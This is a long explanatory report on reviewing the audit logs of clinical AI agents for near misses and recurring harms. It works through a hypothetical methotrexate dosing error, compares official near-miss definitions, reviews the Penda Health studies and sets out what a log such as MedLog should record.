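# Reviewing the audit logs of clinical AI agents for near misses and patterns of harm

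## What is a clinical near miss, and what can an AI agent's log show of it?

A clinical near miss is an error in care that could have harmed a patient but did not, because somebody stopped it or nobody acted on it. Health services have asked staff to report such errors for about twenty years, and the audit logs of AI agents now provide a second source of evidence. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task over several steps, with tools such as record search or order drafting. Its audit log is a time-stamped record of its inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions, and of what people did with its output. Agents in health care answer patients, draft prescriptions and write in medical records, and their logs can contain errors that nobody noticed or that somebody corrected without reporting them. Log review means searching these logs, once an agent is in use, for near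 misses and recurring failures.

### A methotrexate error, step by step

A hypothetical agent handles 20,000 repeat-prescription conversations a month for a group of general practices. In each one, it reads the patient's record, exchanges messages with the patient and drafts a renewal for a clinician to approve. One patient takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. People with this condition take the drug once a week, and a daily dose can kill. The agent drafts the renewal with a daily dose. A pharmacist who checks the drafts before the clinician sees them notices the mistake and changes "daily" to "weekly". The clinician approves the corrected renewal, and the patient collects the right prescription without learning of the mistake.

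The log of this hypothetical conversation opens with the patient's request, the time and the agent's version. The next entry is a tool call in which the agent searches the patient's record, along with the text returned, which lists methotrexate 10 mg but no frequency. The agent then tells the patient that the renewal is on its way to the practice, and a second tool call contains the draft, which specifies 10 mg once daily. The last two entries are the pharmacist's edit and the clinician's approval.

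A reviewer who reads these entries in order can see that the error entered in the draft, which included a frequency that the search result did not. She can also see who stopped the error and how long it went unnoticed, but not why the agent supplied "daily" or what made the pharmacist question it. The log shows this much only because the pharmacist worked in the same system. If a high-street pharmacist had caught the error from the issued prescription, the agent's log would end with the clinician's approval and the conversation would look like a success.

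The error is plausible. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, a proposal for case conferences on the failures of clinical AI, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) describe a constructed case of a 54-year-old woman new to a practice. Her outside records listed methotrexate 10 mg without a frequency, and she asked for a daily refill, as printed on her pill bottle. The language model recommended the daily refill, with routine monitoring. Mui and colleagues write that a safe answer would have identified daily dosing as a high-risk error and called for verification before any refill. They list damage to the mucous membranes, low blood counts, liver injury, infection and death as possible results of following the model's advice. This one constructed case shows that a model can make such an error, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

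In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm to a patient, here a wrong dose in a drafted renewal. The hazard exists in all 20,000 conversations, even if the agent makes no mistakes. A control is a measure that prevents a hazard from causing harm, such as the pharmacist's check. The hazard log, which people write and maintain, lists hazards with their causes, controls and risk ratings. It is a different record from the audit log, most of which software writes. The clinical safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated clinical use. For the hypothetical agent, that argument would depend heavily on the pharmacist, so a near miss that she catches is directly relevant to it.

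In England, two standards govern this work. DCB0129 applies to the system's manufacturer, and DCB0160 to the care organisation that deploys it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions date from 2018, and one reason for the review is that they do not adequately address the risks of newer technologies, including AI.

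### Where the official definitions part

Suppose the pharmacist had missed the hypothetical error, and the patient had taken methotrexate daily for three days, then noticed, stopped, and felt no ill effect. That would be a no-harm incident, because the error reached the patient but caused no discernible harm. Had her blood count fallen, it would be an adverse event, in which care, or the lack of it, harms a patient. The official sources broadly agree on these definitions. They disagree about where a near miss ends and a no-harm incident begins, and chiefly about whether somebody must stop the error before it reaches the patient for it to count as a near miss.

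The World Health Organization (WHO) defines a near miss as "an incident that did not reach the patient" (*Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems*, 2020). In its example, staff connect a unit of blood to the wrong patient's intravenous line, but the error is detected before the transfusion starts. If the transfusion goes ahead and the blood happens to be compatible, WHO calls it a no-harm incident.

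The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has two definitions of a near miss. The Common Formats, AHRQ's standard forms for reporting safety events, define it as WHO does, as an event that did not reach the patient, and use "incident" for an event that did, whether or not it caused harm. *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), an introductory AHRQ guide, instead defines a near miss as an event that failed to injure the patient "only because of chance", whether early detection or sheer luck prevented the injury. In the guide's example, a nurse hands a patient the pills meant for the man in the next bed, and the patient sees that they are not his, does not take them and alerts the nurse.

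The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit, draws the opposite conclusion from almost the same example. Its *Patient Safety Definitions* classifies it as an incident when a patient recognises a wrong medicine and refuses it. It would have been a near miss if the nurse had found the dispensing error herself.

NHS England counts near misses as patient safety incidents and has no separate category for them. Its *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm*, which sets the rules for the national recording service, defines a patient safety incident as anything unexpected or unintended that harmed a patient or could have. Staff record a "prevented incident" as no harm and describe in free text how the intervention protected the patient. In one of the guidance's examples, a patient received an invitation for the wrong procedure and queried it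 before attending, so an error can reach a patient and still count as prevented. NHS England's *NRLS Degree of harm FAQs* (2019), which the current guidance replaces, divided no-harm incidents into those whose impact somebody prevented and those that ran to completion without causing harm.

By their wording, these definitions would sort three versions of the hypothetical methotrexate error as follows.

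| Source | Pharmacist corrects the draft | Patient reads a wrong dose in a message and does not act on it | Patient takes daily doses and comes to no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Near miss | No-harm incident | No-harm incident |
| AHRQ, Common Formats | Near miss | Incident | Incident |
| AHRQ, introductory guide | Near miss | Near miss | Near miss |
| IHI | Near miss | Incident | Incident |
| NHS England | Incident, no harm | Incident, no harm | Incident, no harm |

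NHS England (last row) asks staff to grade the harm that occurred and not to speculate about worse harm that might have. A draft that could have killed the patient therefore gets the same grade as a trivial slip if neither caused harm, and reviewers can tell the two apart only by reading the free text.

Practitioners also lack clear agreement on what a near miss is, as Woodier, Burnett and Sampson found in *Updating Eindhoven* (2024) when they consulted health professionals, regulators and people from other high-reliability industries. A single written definition does not settle the matter. Researchers at Imam Abdulrahman Bin Faisal University, in *Exploring the Accuracy of Near-miss Reporting* (2026), checked 2,805 near-miss reports from one hospital against WHO's criteria and found that 84% met them. Many of the roughly 450 mislabelled events, especially in reports about patient care and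 workplace safety, had reached a patient or even harmed one.

Reviewers can record the facts of an event instead of only labelling it. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) proposes a scheme in which hospital staff note whether the event reached the patient and, in a separate field, whether it was discovered through a person, an alarm, the patient or chance. The paper illustrates the scheme with synthetic data. Separating these facts still makes sense for log review, because reviewers can use them to work out the label under whichever definition a regulator prefers.

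### When the error is a message to the patient

In another version of the hypothetical conversation, the patient asks how often to take the methotrexate, and the agent answers "once a day". The pharmacist checks drafts but not messages, so nobody reviews the answer before the patient sees it.

If a near miss has to stop before it reaches the patient, an agent's messages to patients can never contain one. Every wrong answer is at least an incident once the patient reads it, because advice is itself a form of care and the agent has delivered it. IHI also counts its example as an incident, although the patient swallowed nothing. In WHO's example, the wrong blood already hangs from the patient's line and the case still counts as a near miss, so "reach" seems to mean that the wrong treatment begins. One could argue from this that a wrong answer reaches nobody until the patient swallows a tablet,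 but that argument overlooks that the advice is care too.

A count of such incidents would mix a patient who trusted the label on the box and ignored the agent with a patient who took seven doses in a week, which matters more than what the incidents are called. The difference between the two cases is whether anyone acted on the agent's answer. For an agent that talks to patients, the workable definition of a near miss is therefore the broad one, which includes errors that nobody acted on as well as errors that somebody stopped. A review also needs a field that As'ad's scheme lacks, to record whether the answer was "acted on", "not acted on" or "unknown".

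Reviewers will often have to record the outcome as "unknown". The log ends when the conversation does, and the patient may then have ignored the answer, rung the pharmacy to check it, or ended up in hospital. Sometimes the patient writes back with a clue, for example that the box has a different instruction on it. Otherwise the reviewer has to learn the outcome from a later entry in the medical record, dispensing data or a phone call to the patient. WHO describes a related limit in aviation, where flight data can show that a plane broke its altitude limits but not always why, and the explanation comes from further enquiry or the crew's confidential reports. The agent's log is more limited in one respect, because a flight recorder runs until the plane has landed. A reviewer who finds a wrong answer followed by silence should not file it as a near miss, because nobody has checked that the outcome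 was good.

### Testing, blocking and monitoring

Log review is easy to confuse with other safety work on the same agent, such as testing. Before release, a team tests the agent on prepared cases, which can only cover situations the team thought of or had data for. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), also assigns to this stage the task of documenting the risks already known from development, testing and local validation, and rating each by severity and likelihood. Log review instead starts from what patients actually wrote and what was missing from their records.

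In live blocking, software checks each output during the conversation and holds back any that breaks a rule. Mui and colleagues recommend this for their methotrexate case, with a fixed check on the drug's dosing frequency. This control acts within moments, but only on errors that somebody foresaw. A log review can find errors for which no rule exists yet, although it may come weeks later and cannot prevent anything in the conversation under review.

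Tracking average performance is a different use of the same logs. If 99.9% of the hypothetical agent's drafts are correct, the other 0.1% comes to 20 wrong drafts a month, and the average is the same whether those are 20 misspelt instructions or 20 daily doses of methotrexate. Such monitoring can show that performance has shifted but, as Mui and colleagues point out, it rarely explains why a particular failure occurred or what anyone should do about it.

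### The steps of a review

The case conference that Mui and colleagues propose begins once somebody has identified an event. In a log review, finding the events is a large part of the work, and it comes first. For the hypothetical agent the steps would run in this order:

1. Record. The system keeps a log of every conversation, complete enough for a stranger to reconstruct what happened.
2. Screen. Rules or a language model sort all 20,000 conversations into those that need human review and those that do not. A pattern that marks a case for review is a trigger, and the pharmacist's change from "daily" to "weekly" would be one.
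3. Sample. Reviewers also read a random selection of the conversations that screening passed, because a screen gives no sign of what it has missed. The share of these that they find unsafe is the false-negative rate of the unflagged group.
4. Adjudicate. Qualified reviewers decide whether each case was unsafe, how severe it could have been and why it happened.
5. Group. They put together cases with a common cause, for instance every renewal in which the record lacked a frequency and the agent supplied one.
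6. Act. The manufacturer or the deployer changes the agent or its controls, and the clinical safety officer, the clinician responsible for the safety work under the English standards, updates the hazard log and, where the finding undercuts its argument, the safety case.

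## Why search the logs instead of waiting for incident reports?

Hospitals and general practices mostly learn of safety events when somebody reports them. To report an event, a staff member has to notice that something went wrong, think it worth reporting and find time to fill in a form. Most events go unreported because one of these steps doesn't happen, and problems are even harder to notice when AI is involved.

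### How much reporting misses

Researchers measure under-reporting by looking for harm in medical records and then checking how much of it staff had reported. Classen, Resar and colleagues did this with 795 patient records from three American hospitals in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (2011). They found 393 adverse events using all their methods combined. Reviewers who searched the records for triggers (signs of possible harm) found 354 of them, and the hospitals' voluntary reports contained four.

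*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that hospital reporting systems held about 14% of the harmful events in a national sample of Medicare patients. Hospital administrators said that staff had not considered another 61% reportable, and that staff normally report events like the remaining 25% but had not reported these. A more recent paper, *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, cites an estimate that official records omit over 95% of the events documented in medical records. The figures vary with what each researcher counted as an event, but in all of them most events went unreported. They cover harm and not near misses, which are harder to count this way because an error that somebody corrected in time may leave nothing in the medical record.

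ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, blames underreporting on overly complex reporting systems and workplaces where staff do not feel safe to speak up, according to TechTarget. *Beyond the report*, a study of 400 incident reports and staff interviews at one maternity service, found that staff weigh the personal risk of filing a report, so reports are not a neutral sample of what went wrong. A legal duty to report helps only partly. Pennsylvania requires its licensed facilities to report every event that harmed a patient or could have (Ro, 2026, *Analysis of Serious Medication Error Events Reported to PA-PSRS in 2025*), but a hospital cannot report an event that nobody there recognised.

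### What changes when AI is involved

Patients and their families are often the first to detect harm, but Joyce and colleagues point out that much clinical AI is invisible to them, so they may not report its errors, or may report an event without mentioning the AI. Some clinicians also do not know that a tool in their workflow uses AI. Joyce and colleagues therefore expect both under-reporting and misattribution. Their white paper draws on an expert workshop and conversations with health systems, and does not measure how common either problem is.

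Pennsylvania's reports give some idea of what misattribution looks like. Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, looked for AI involvement in a limited sample of the state's reports. In most of them, the AI had prevented or detected a problem, for instance by finding something on a scan that a human reader had missed. In a few, it had caused or contributed to a problem. One program misread an image, and another, newly installed on a monitoring device, sent staff so many notifications that they saw an urgent finding late.

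Taylor warns against taking the small number as reassurance. An analyst can find an AI-related report only if the reporter wrote "AI" or the product's name, which a reporter who did not know about the AI could not have done. A clinician may also follow a wrong recommendation and learn of the mistake much later, if at all. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), the state agency that analyses the reports, now asks staff to include "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and the software's name in the narrative.

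Reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have similar gaps, although they concern devices already known to contain AI. Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 of them in 2024 and judged that AI might have played a part in 108. Another 148 held too little information to tell. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) likewise concludes, from several earlier and later studies of devices on the market, that the counts often cannot isolate the AI's contribution and that they lack a reliable denominator, the number of times the product was used. Without that number, ten reports about a tool could mean ten failures in a hundred uses or in a million.

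Fluent errors are also easy to miss. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human-factors centre at the American health system MedStar, described simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using AI-generated drafts. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians failed to catch it, he said at an event covered in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). The miss rate in real clinics may differ, but physicians can't report errors they don't notice.

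Some health systems have begun to add a field for AI to their incident report forms. Duke Health is adding an AI flag to its safety reporting system, and flagged events go to both the usual safety team and a clinical reviewer who knows about AI. ECRI has opened its national reporting network to errors and near misses that involve AI. MedStar's form also has an AI option, but Ratwani called it "a weak solution" because staff may blame a problem on something other than AI.

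In the hypothetical methotrexate case, the pharmacist who changes "daily" to "weekly" may not file a report, because she has already fixed the error and has more drafts to check. If she files one, she may well call it a prescribing error. Suppose the agent makes the same mistake once at each of six practices in the group. Each pharmacist would see one error, and nobody would see that the same software made all six. A reviewer searching the logs could find the six drafts together, all with the same version number.

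### The Penda Health study

The most detailed comparison of reports with logged AI output comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, runs in the background of the electronic record and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what the clinician enters. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a serious problem the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. AI Consult does not message patients or draft prescriptions, so it is simpler than the hypothetical agent.

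*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the introduction of AI Consult at 15 Penda clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the rest, it ran in "shadow mode", logging its responses without showing them to anyone. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579 (20,589 with AI Consult and 18,990 without). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

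A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The researchers also examined Penda's patient safety reports, which any member of staff can file for harm or a near miss. The customer service team often files one after hearing from a patient. In ten weeks staff filed 12 reports, five about visits without the tool and seven about visits with it.

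For each event, reviewers asked whether care had fallen short, how severe the event was, and whether AI Consult had contributed to the harm or could have reduced it. The shadow logs let them ask the last question even when the clinician had seen no alert.

| What the reviewers concluded | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| An alert might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen or followed it | 3 | 3 |
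| The tool failed to suggest a safer course | 0 | 3 |
| The tool could not have helped, mostly because nobody had entered the necessary details | 2 | 1 |
| The tool's advice caused harm | 0 | 0 |

One patient died in each group. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat had seen a clinician without the tool, and the shadow log contained several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen had seen a clinician with the tool, which had issued red alerts about oxygen. The reviewers could not tell whether the clinician saw them, because early in the rollout the alerts did not appear reliably and the system did not yet record whether anyone had acknowledged them.

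Twelve reports are enough to learn from case by case but far too few to compare the groups. Chance easily produces a difference of seven against five, and a tool that made care somewhat safer or somewhat more dangerous could produce the same counts. The zero in the last row is also weak evidence, because a clinician who follows bad advice without noticing has no reason to file a report, and if harm surfaces later, it looks like the clinician's own mistake.

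The physicians' ratings show roughly how much the reports left out. The physicians found a clinically meaningful treatment error in 68.1% of visits where the tool's final verdict on treatment was red, and even in 33.6% of those where it was green. Staff filed about one report for every 3,300 visits. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since most of these errors probably hurt nobody and two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. But no plausible correction would bring the two rates close together.

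Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to inappropriate prescribing. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. Joyce and colleagues recommend quick feedback buttons as an early warning, but clinicians at Penda pressed thumbs up or thumbs down on only 12.5% of the tool's responses.

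### What later reviews at Penda found

A later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Instead of relying on staff to report harm, research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and lost touch with only about 1% of them. They learned of 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths), and an independent panel judged none of them related to the AI. The rate was roughly 3.4 events per 1,000 patients, compared with 0.3 safety reports per 1,000 visits in the earlier study. The two rates measure different things, because a patient can end up in hospital after faultless care, but the phone calls uncovered outcomes that a reporting system would capture only by luck.

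The trial found no significant difference in treatment failure between the groups. Agweyu and colleagues caution that it was too small to detect rare severe harm, and that finding no difference in adverse events does not prove that care with the tool is as safe as care without it. Detecting a modest difference in rare severe harm would take more than 100,000 patients.

Their panel also read 1,000 red alerts from the tool and rated 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as plainly so. Reviewers could find these 42 alerts even if no one had been hurt. Whether each was a near miss depends on what the clinician did next. Clinicians fully followed the advice in about a fifth of the 1,000 cases and partly followed it in more than half.

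An earlier version of AI Consult, which gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it, did worse in a similar review. Agweyu and colleagues' *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports that physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115, or 7.8%. Penda's own quality team had audited 100 random cases early in that version's deployment and found no unsafe output among the 99 it could assess. If the true rate had been 7.8% at the time, the audit should have found about eight, and the probability of finding none would have been well below one in a thousand, so chance almost certainly doesn't explain the gap. The tool or its use may have changed in between, or the two teams may have applied different standards of harm, in which case the results depend heavily on who reviews the records.

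Few other developers have looked this closely. The systematic review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* covered 11 studies. Only two had planned structured monitoring of adverse events, and none reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode the AI's advice.

### Why near misses are thought informative

Most of what a log review finds will have harmed nobody. The usual argument for spending clinicians' time on it anyway goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers have drawn these numbers as a triangle ever since. Many took the ratio to be fixed and so believed they could predict the number of large accidents by counting small ones.

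There is little to support a fixed ratio. The safety engineer Fred Manuele pointed out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that the data behind Heinrich's numbers are not available to check. Frank Bird, who analysed accident reports from 297 companies in 1969, found 600 near misses for each serious injury, with different categories in between. Minor accidents can also become rarer while the danger of a disaster stays the same. At a refinery, for example, slips and falls have little to do with what causes explosions. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the independent panel that investigated BP's American refineries concluded that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe.

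The common-cause hypothesis is that near misses and harmful accidents have the same causes. If it holds, a team that removes the cause of a near miss also prevents some future harm, whatever the ratio of near misses to accidents. In *Accident versus Near Miss Causation* (2004), Wright and van der Schaaf argued that researchers had often confused this hypothesis with the claim about the ratio, and they tested it separately on events from British railways. They sorted the events by outcome (injury or death, damage, near miss) and compared how often each of 21 types of cause appeared in each group. Only three types differed significantly. They called this qualified support for the hypothesis, which seems fair because they studied one industry and their test could have missed small differences.

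For an AI agent, the hypothesis is plausible within a single hazard. A dosing frequency missing from the record can lead the agent to write the same wrong draft on two different days, and the pharmacist may catch it on only one of them. The agent makes the same error both times, and only the result of the pharmacist's check differs. But the hypothesis gives no reason to think that finding misspelt instructions, however many, helps reviewers learn about methotrexate errors.

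Counts of near misses can still mislead, even within one hazard. Suppose the hypothetical agent drafts 20 wrong methotrexate prescriptions a month. In the first month the pharmacist catches 19, which count as near misses, and one reaches a patient. The next month she is covering for a colleague and catches 15, so five reach patients. Near misses have fallen by about a fifth, while errors that reach patients have risen fivefold. The pharmacist also catches only the kinds of error she can recognise. Daily methotrexate is a well-known mistake, but she may never catch a dose that looks ordinary and is too high for one patient's kidneys.

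### What only a report holds

Logs also miss some harms. At Penda, people reported the deaths, and reviewers used the logs only afterwards, to find out what the tool had advised. AI Consult could not have helped in three of the 12 reported events, mostly because the necessary details were never in the record. Someone reading only the tool's output would have had no reason to look at those three events more closely.

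A person can also notice when something is missing. The Patient Safety Authority describes a nurse whose pager stopped receiving heart-monitor alarms one Sunday night. She tested her colleagues' pagers, found that none worked, and posted a nurse at the monitor. The fault affected the whole hospital, and no other unit had noticed it.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for incident reporting for AI in general. They call it a form of passive surveillance, which works only if people have an incentive to report, but they still value it for finding rare, severe failures that nobody foresaw in testing. They propose requiring reports only for narrowly defined severe events at first and keeping reports of lesser events voluntary, because a vague duty to report everything would produce a lot of poor data.

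*From model failure to system harm* lists what a useful AI incident report would contain, including the product and version, the input, the output, the user's response, the action that followed, the severity and the number of uses. Hardly any pharmacist could fill in all of that. If the form included the conversation's reference number, a reviewer could get the version, the input and the output from the log, and the pharmacist would only have to write down what made her doubt the dose and what happened to the patient.

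## What must a log record so that an event can be reconstructed?

Electronic health record systems in hospitals and general practices already write a time-stamped entry whenever an account opens or changes a patient's record, and researchers have used these access logs to study how clinicians work. If the hypothetical agent drafts daily methotrexate, the access log will show that an account opened the patient's medication list at 09:14 and saved a draft prescription shortly afterwards. It will not show the model's input, output or version, and without these a reviewer can't tell where "daily" came from.

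Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) found no widely adopted standard that fills this gap, and they propose one called MedLog in *A global log for medical AI*. They modelled it on syslog, the protocol that computers and network devices from many manufacturers use to send event messages to a central server. They have tried MedLog in four deployments in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. Only one of these used a language model, to answer fixed questions for a report on sepsis care, and none involved an agent that talks to patients. They leave demonstrating MedLog with agents to future work, so it is for now a careful list of what to record, with little evidence of how well it works for agents.

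### The nine fields

A MedLog record describes one invocation of a model, in which software sends the model an input and waits for an answer. An agent usually needs several invocations to finish a task. The hypothetical conversation has three. The first produces the search of the patient's record, the second produces the message to the patient, and the third produces the draft. The table shows the record of the third invocation, with invented times and identifiers.

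| Field | What it holds | The hypothetical methotrexate draft |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Identifiers, times, protocol version | Event E3 in run R1, parent event E2, 09:14:31 |
| Model | The model and its version, with references to its documentation | Model name and exact version |
| User | The process that called the model and, where possible, whoever set that process going | The renewal agent, at the patient's request |
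| Target | The person or item that the output concerns | The patient's record number |
| Inputs | Prompts, instructions and data | Instructions, version 12; the patient's request; the search result, "methotrexate 10 mg", with no frequency |
| Artifacts (optional) | Material from intermediate steps, such as retrieved text, reasoning and exchanges between agents | The search query, everything the search returned, any reasoning the model wrote |
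| Outputs | What the patient or clinician receives | Draft renewal, 10 mg once daily |
| Outcomes | Clinical actions and results that followed | Pharmacist changed "daily" to "weekly" at 10:02; clinician approved at 10:20; pharmacy dispensed a weekly dose two days later |
| Feedback | Ratings and comments | "Weekly drug, no frequency on record" |

The run identifier links the three records, and the parent identifier shows which step led to which. Without them, a reviewer starting from the draft would have to guess from the times and the patient's number which search led to it.

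The boundary between the last two fields, outcomes and feedback, is unclear. A clinician's response to an output seems to count as an outcome under MedLog's definitions, but researchers in the Vietnamese pilot used the feedback field to record whether clinicians had handled or ignored an alert. Either choice works if every site makes the same one. If some sites store the pharmacist's edit as an outcome and others as feedback, a search of one field will overlook some near misses.

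### Building the record from messages

The software builds a MedLog record in stages, by sending messages to a collector through a connection that accepts new entries but does not give access to old ones. It sends the first message when the invocation starts, with the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages carry the same event identifier and add the other fields as they become available. For the hypothetical draft, one message at 09:14 would add the output, another at 10:02 would add the pharmacist's edit, and a third, two days later, would add the dispensing record.

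Suppose a patient asks for a renewal and the connection to the model breaks before the model answers. The software has already logged the request, so a reviewer can see an input with no output and tell that the agent failed. If the software wrote its log only after receiving an answer, there would be no record of this conversation.

A log must record the steps of a run as well as its final answer, because a step can fail and the answer can still look normal. Clinicians at Duke's health system use a tool called Scout to search a patient's record in plain language. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a subagent, which retrieves evidence for the main agent, could occasionally fail partway through. Scout might then have written an answer with no evidence behind it. The developers found and corrected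 the fault during testing, but they could not have told such an answer from a sound one using a log of final answers alone. The logger in *LeakBench* (2026), a test of agents that build clinical prediction models, stores the tool output at every step and records every failed call, including failures caused by a network outage or a busy server at the supplier.

### What agents add

When an AI system answers a single question, a reviewer can read the input beside the output. An agent gathers much of its input as it works, so the log must contain the exact text of each search and whatever it returned. In the hypothetical case, the decisive evidence is a word missing from a search result, which a reviewer could not see from an entry that records only "medication search, successful".

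The order of events may not show which document the agent used. Suppose it had also retrieved an old hospital letter that mentioned a different drug "once daily". A chronological log would show that both documents arrived before the draft, but not which one the draft drew on. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes software that infers from such logs a map of which steps depended on which. Its developers tried it on records of agents doing scientific tasks, and they acknowledge that there is not yet a set of known correct answers to check the maps against. A reviewer could use a map as a lead, but would still have to read the documents.

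Logs need to record handovers between agents in the same way. If one agent summarises the patient's record and a second drafts the renewal from that summary, the summary can omit the word "weekly". The second agent's log would then show a reasonable draft based on a faulty summary, and a reviewer could find the error only by comparing the summary with the original text.

The agent's written instructions also change, often while the model stays the same. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task in Scout found that the model sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up wrongly. The developers told it to copy medication details word for word and to calculate nothing. Yeh and colleagues report that the developers added this instruction first to the task under test, then to its saved version, and finally to the general instructions for all users. No faulty output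 had reached a patient's chart. If one had, reviewers would have needed to know the version of the instructions as well as the model's version, which would not have shown which answers came from before the correction.

Finally, the log should record what people did with the output. Reviewers can't tell from an "approved" entry whether a clinician checked the dose against the record or clicked through 30 drafts in a minute. Useful details include the text before and after an edit, who made it and when, and whether the person had the draft open. Reviewers of the infant's death at Penda Health lacked this last kind of detail. Rejected drafts need particular care because they never become prescriptions, so the agent's log may be the only record of them.

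### Whose action was it?

Many software tools access the health record through an existing account because that is quicker than creating a new one. Suppose the agent works under Dr Shah's login. The access log then shows that Dr Shah opened the medication list at 09:14 and saved a draft for daily methotrexate. She may have been seeing another patient at the time. If the two entries were a fraction of a second apart, a reviewer could suspect software but could not prove it. A search for the agent's errors would miss this one.

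Shared service accounts, which belong to software instead of a person, cause a similar problem. NHIMG, an industry site about the identities of machines and AI agents, warns that when several agents and older systems use the same credentials, it becomes unclear which of them took an action. Imprivata (2026), a company that sells access-control products, argues that health systems need to know what opened a record and why, not only that it was opened. Both sources are commercial, but the problem follows directly from how logins work.

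MedLog requires at least the name of the process that called the model, and recommends recording the chain of people and systems behind it where possible. Noori and colleagues note that this chain is easier to establish in an outpatient clinic than on a ward, where a team looks after the patient. The simplest remedy for the hypothetical agent is to give it its own account and to record separate entries for the patient who asked, the pharmacist who edited and the clinician who approved.

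Attribution also depends on protecting the log from tampering. This matters most when a manufacturer keeps the log of its own agent, since it may share the blame for an error. Duke's security reviewers required an audit log that others could verify independently, and the developers now send Scout's prompts and responses to a separate system for protected health data. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, would attach a cryptographic signature to each tool call and decision to reveal later tampering. *LeakBench* stores a hash of each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anybody alters them. These methods protect an entry after the software has written it, but they don't detect or correct an entry that was wrong from the start.

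Ordinary faults are probably more common than tampering. Yeh and colleagues began with 82,171 Scout records and discarded 1,706, about 2%, mostly because they were duplicates or their data seemed to have shifted into the wrong columns. In the hypothetical log, a duplicate would turn one methotrexate near miss into two. If each event has a unique identifier, reviewers can catch the duplicate before counting.

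### Outcomes that arrive late

The outcome is the hardest of the nine fields to fill. Suppose nobody catches the hypothetical error, and the patient goes into hospital five weeks later with a dangerously low blood count. The hospital uses a different record system, so the practice's log still shows an approved renewal and a satisfied patient.

To complete the record, somebody has to match the admission to the patient and then decide whether the prescription caused it. Noori and colleagues list several ways to make the link, including a clinician's statement, closeness in time and an automated query, and they recommend recording how strong each link is. A hospital doctor's note of "methotrexate toxicity, patient taking it daily" is much better evidence than an automated query that finds an admission within 60 days of a renewal. Even when one event closely follows another, the first may not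 have caused the second. In the Swiss pilot, clinicians ordered more blood tests after the model's alarms, but the patient's decline might have prompted both the alarm and the test.

For outcomes still marked "unknown", it would help to record the date someone last checked, so that reviewers can tell "no admission found by 1 June" from "nobody has checked".

### Answers that nobody can reproduce

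A reviewer could investigate the hypothetical draft by giving the model the same input and seeing whether it writes "daily" again. Often this is impossible because the supplier has retired the model. The supplier may also have changed the model without changing its name. The *LeakBench* logger records the model the software requested and the identifier the supplier returned, and flags any difference. According to its documentation, this comparison does not establish a fixed version, because the only evidence is the supplier's own label. A hospital that uses a model with downloadable weights can keep a copy. The University of California San Diego could have done so in the MedLog pilot, where it ran a Llama model on a virtual machine in Amazon's cloud.

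An unchanged model may answer the same question differently when rerun, because most language models choose their words partly at random. In San Diego, repeated answers to the same question about the same notes agreed 95.4% of the time on average. If the hypothetical model writes "daily" once in 20 attempts, a single rerun will probably produce a correct draft, which would not rule out the original error. The log therefore has to contain the original answer word for word, along with the settings that control the randomness. *LeakBench* keeps the settings the software sent separate from those in its configuration, since the two can differ.

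Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and a MedLog record can include it among the artifacts. The model generates this reasoning too, and it can be fluent and plausible but unrelated to whatever produced the answer. Suppliers may also return only a summary of it. *AGENTSAFE* describes a hypothetical case in which hospital staff use recorded reasoning steps to reconstruct exactly how a diagnostic agent reached its conclusion, which overstates what those steps can show.

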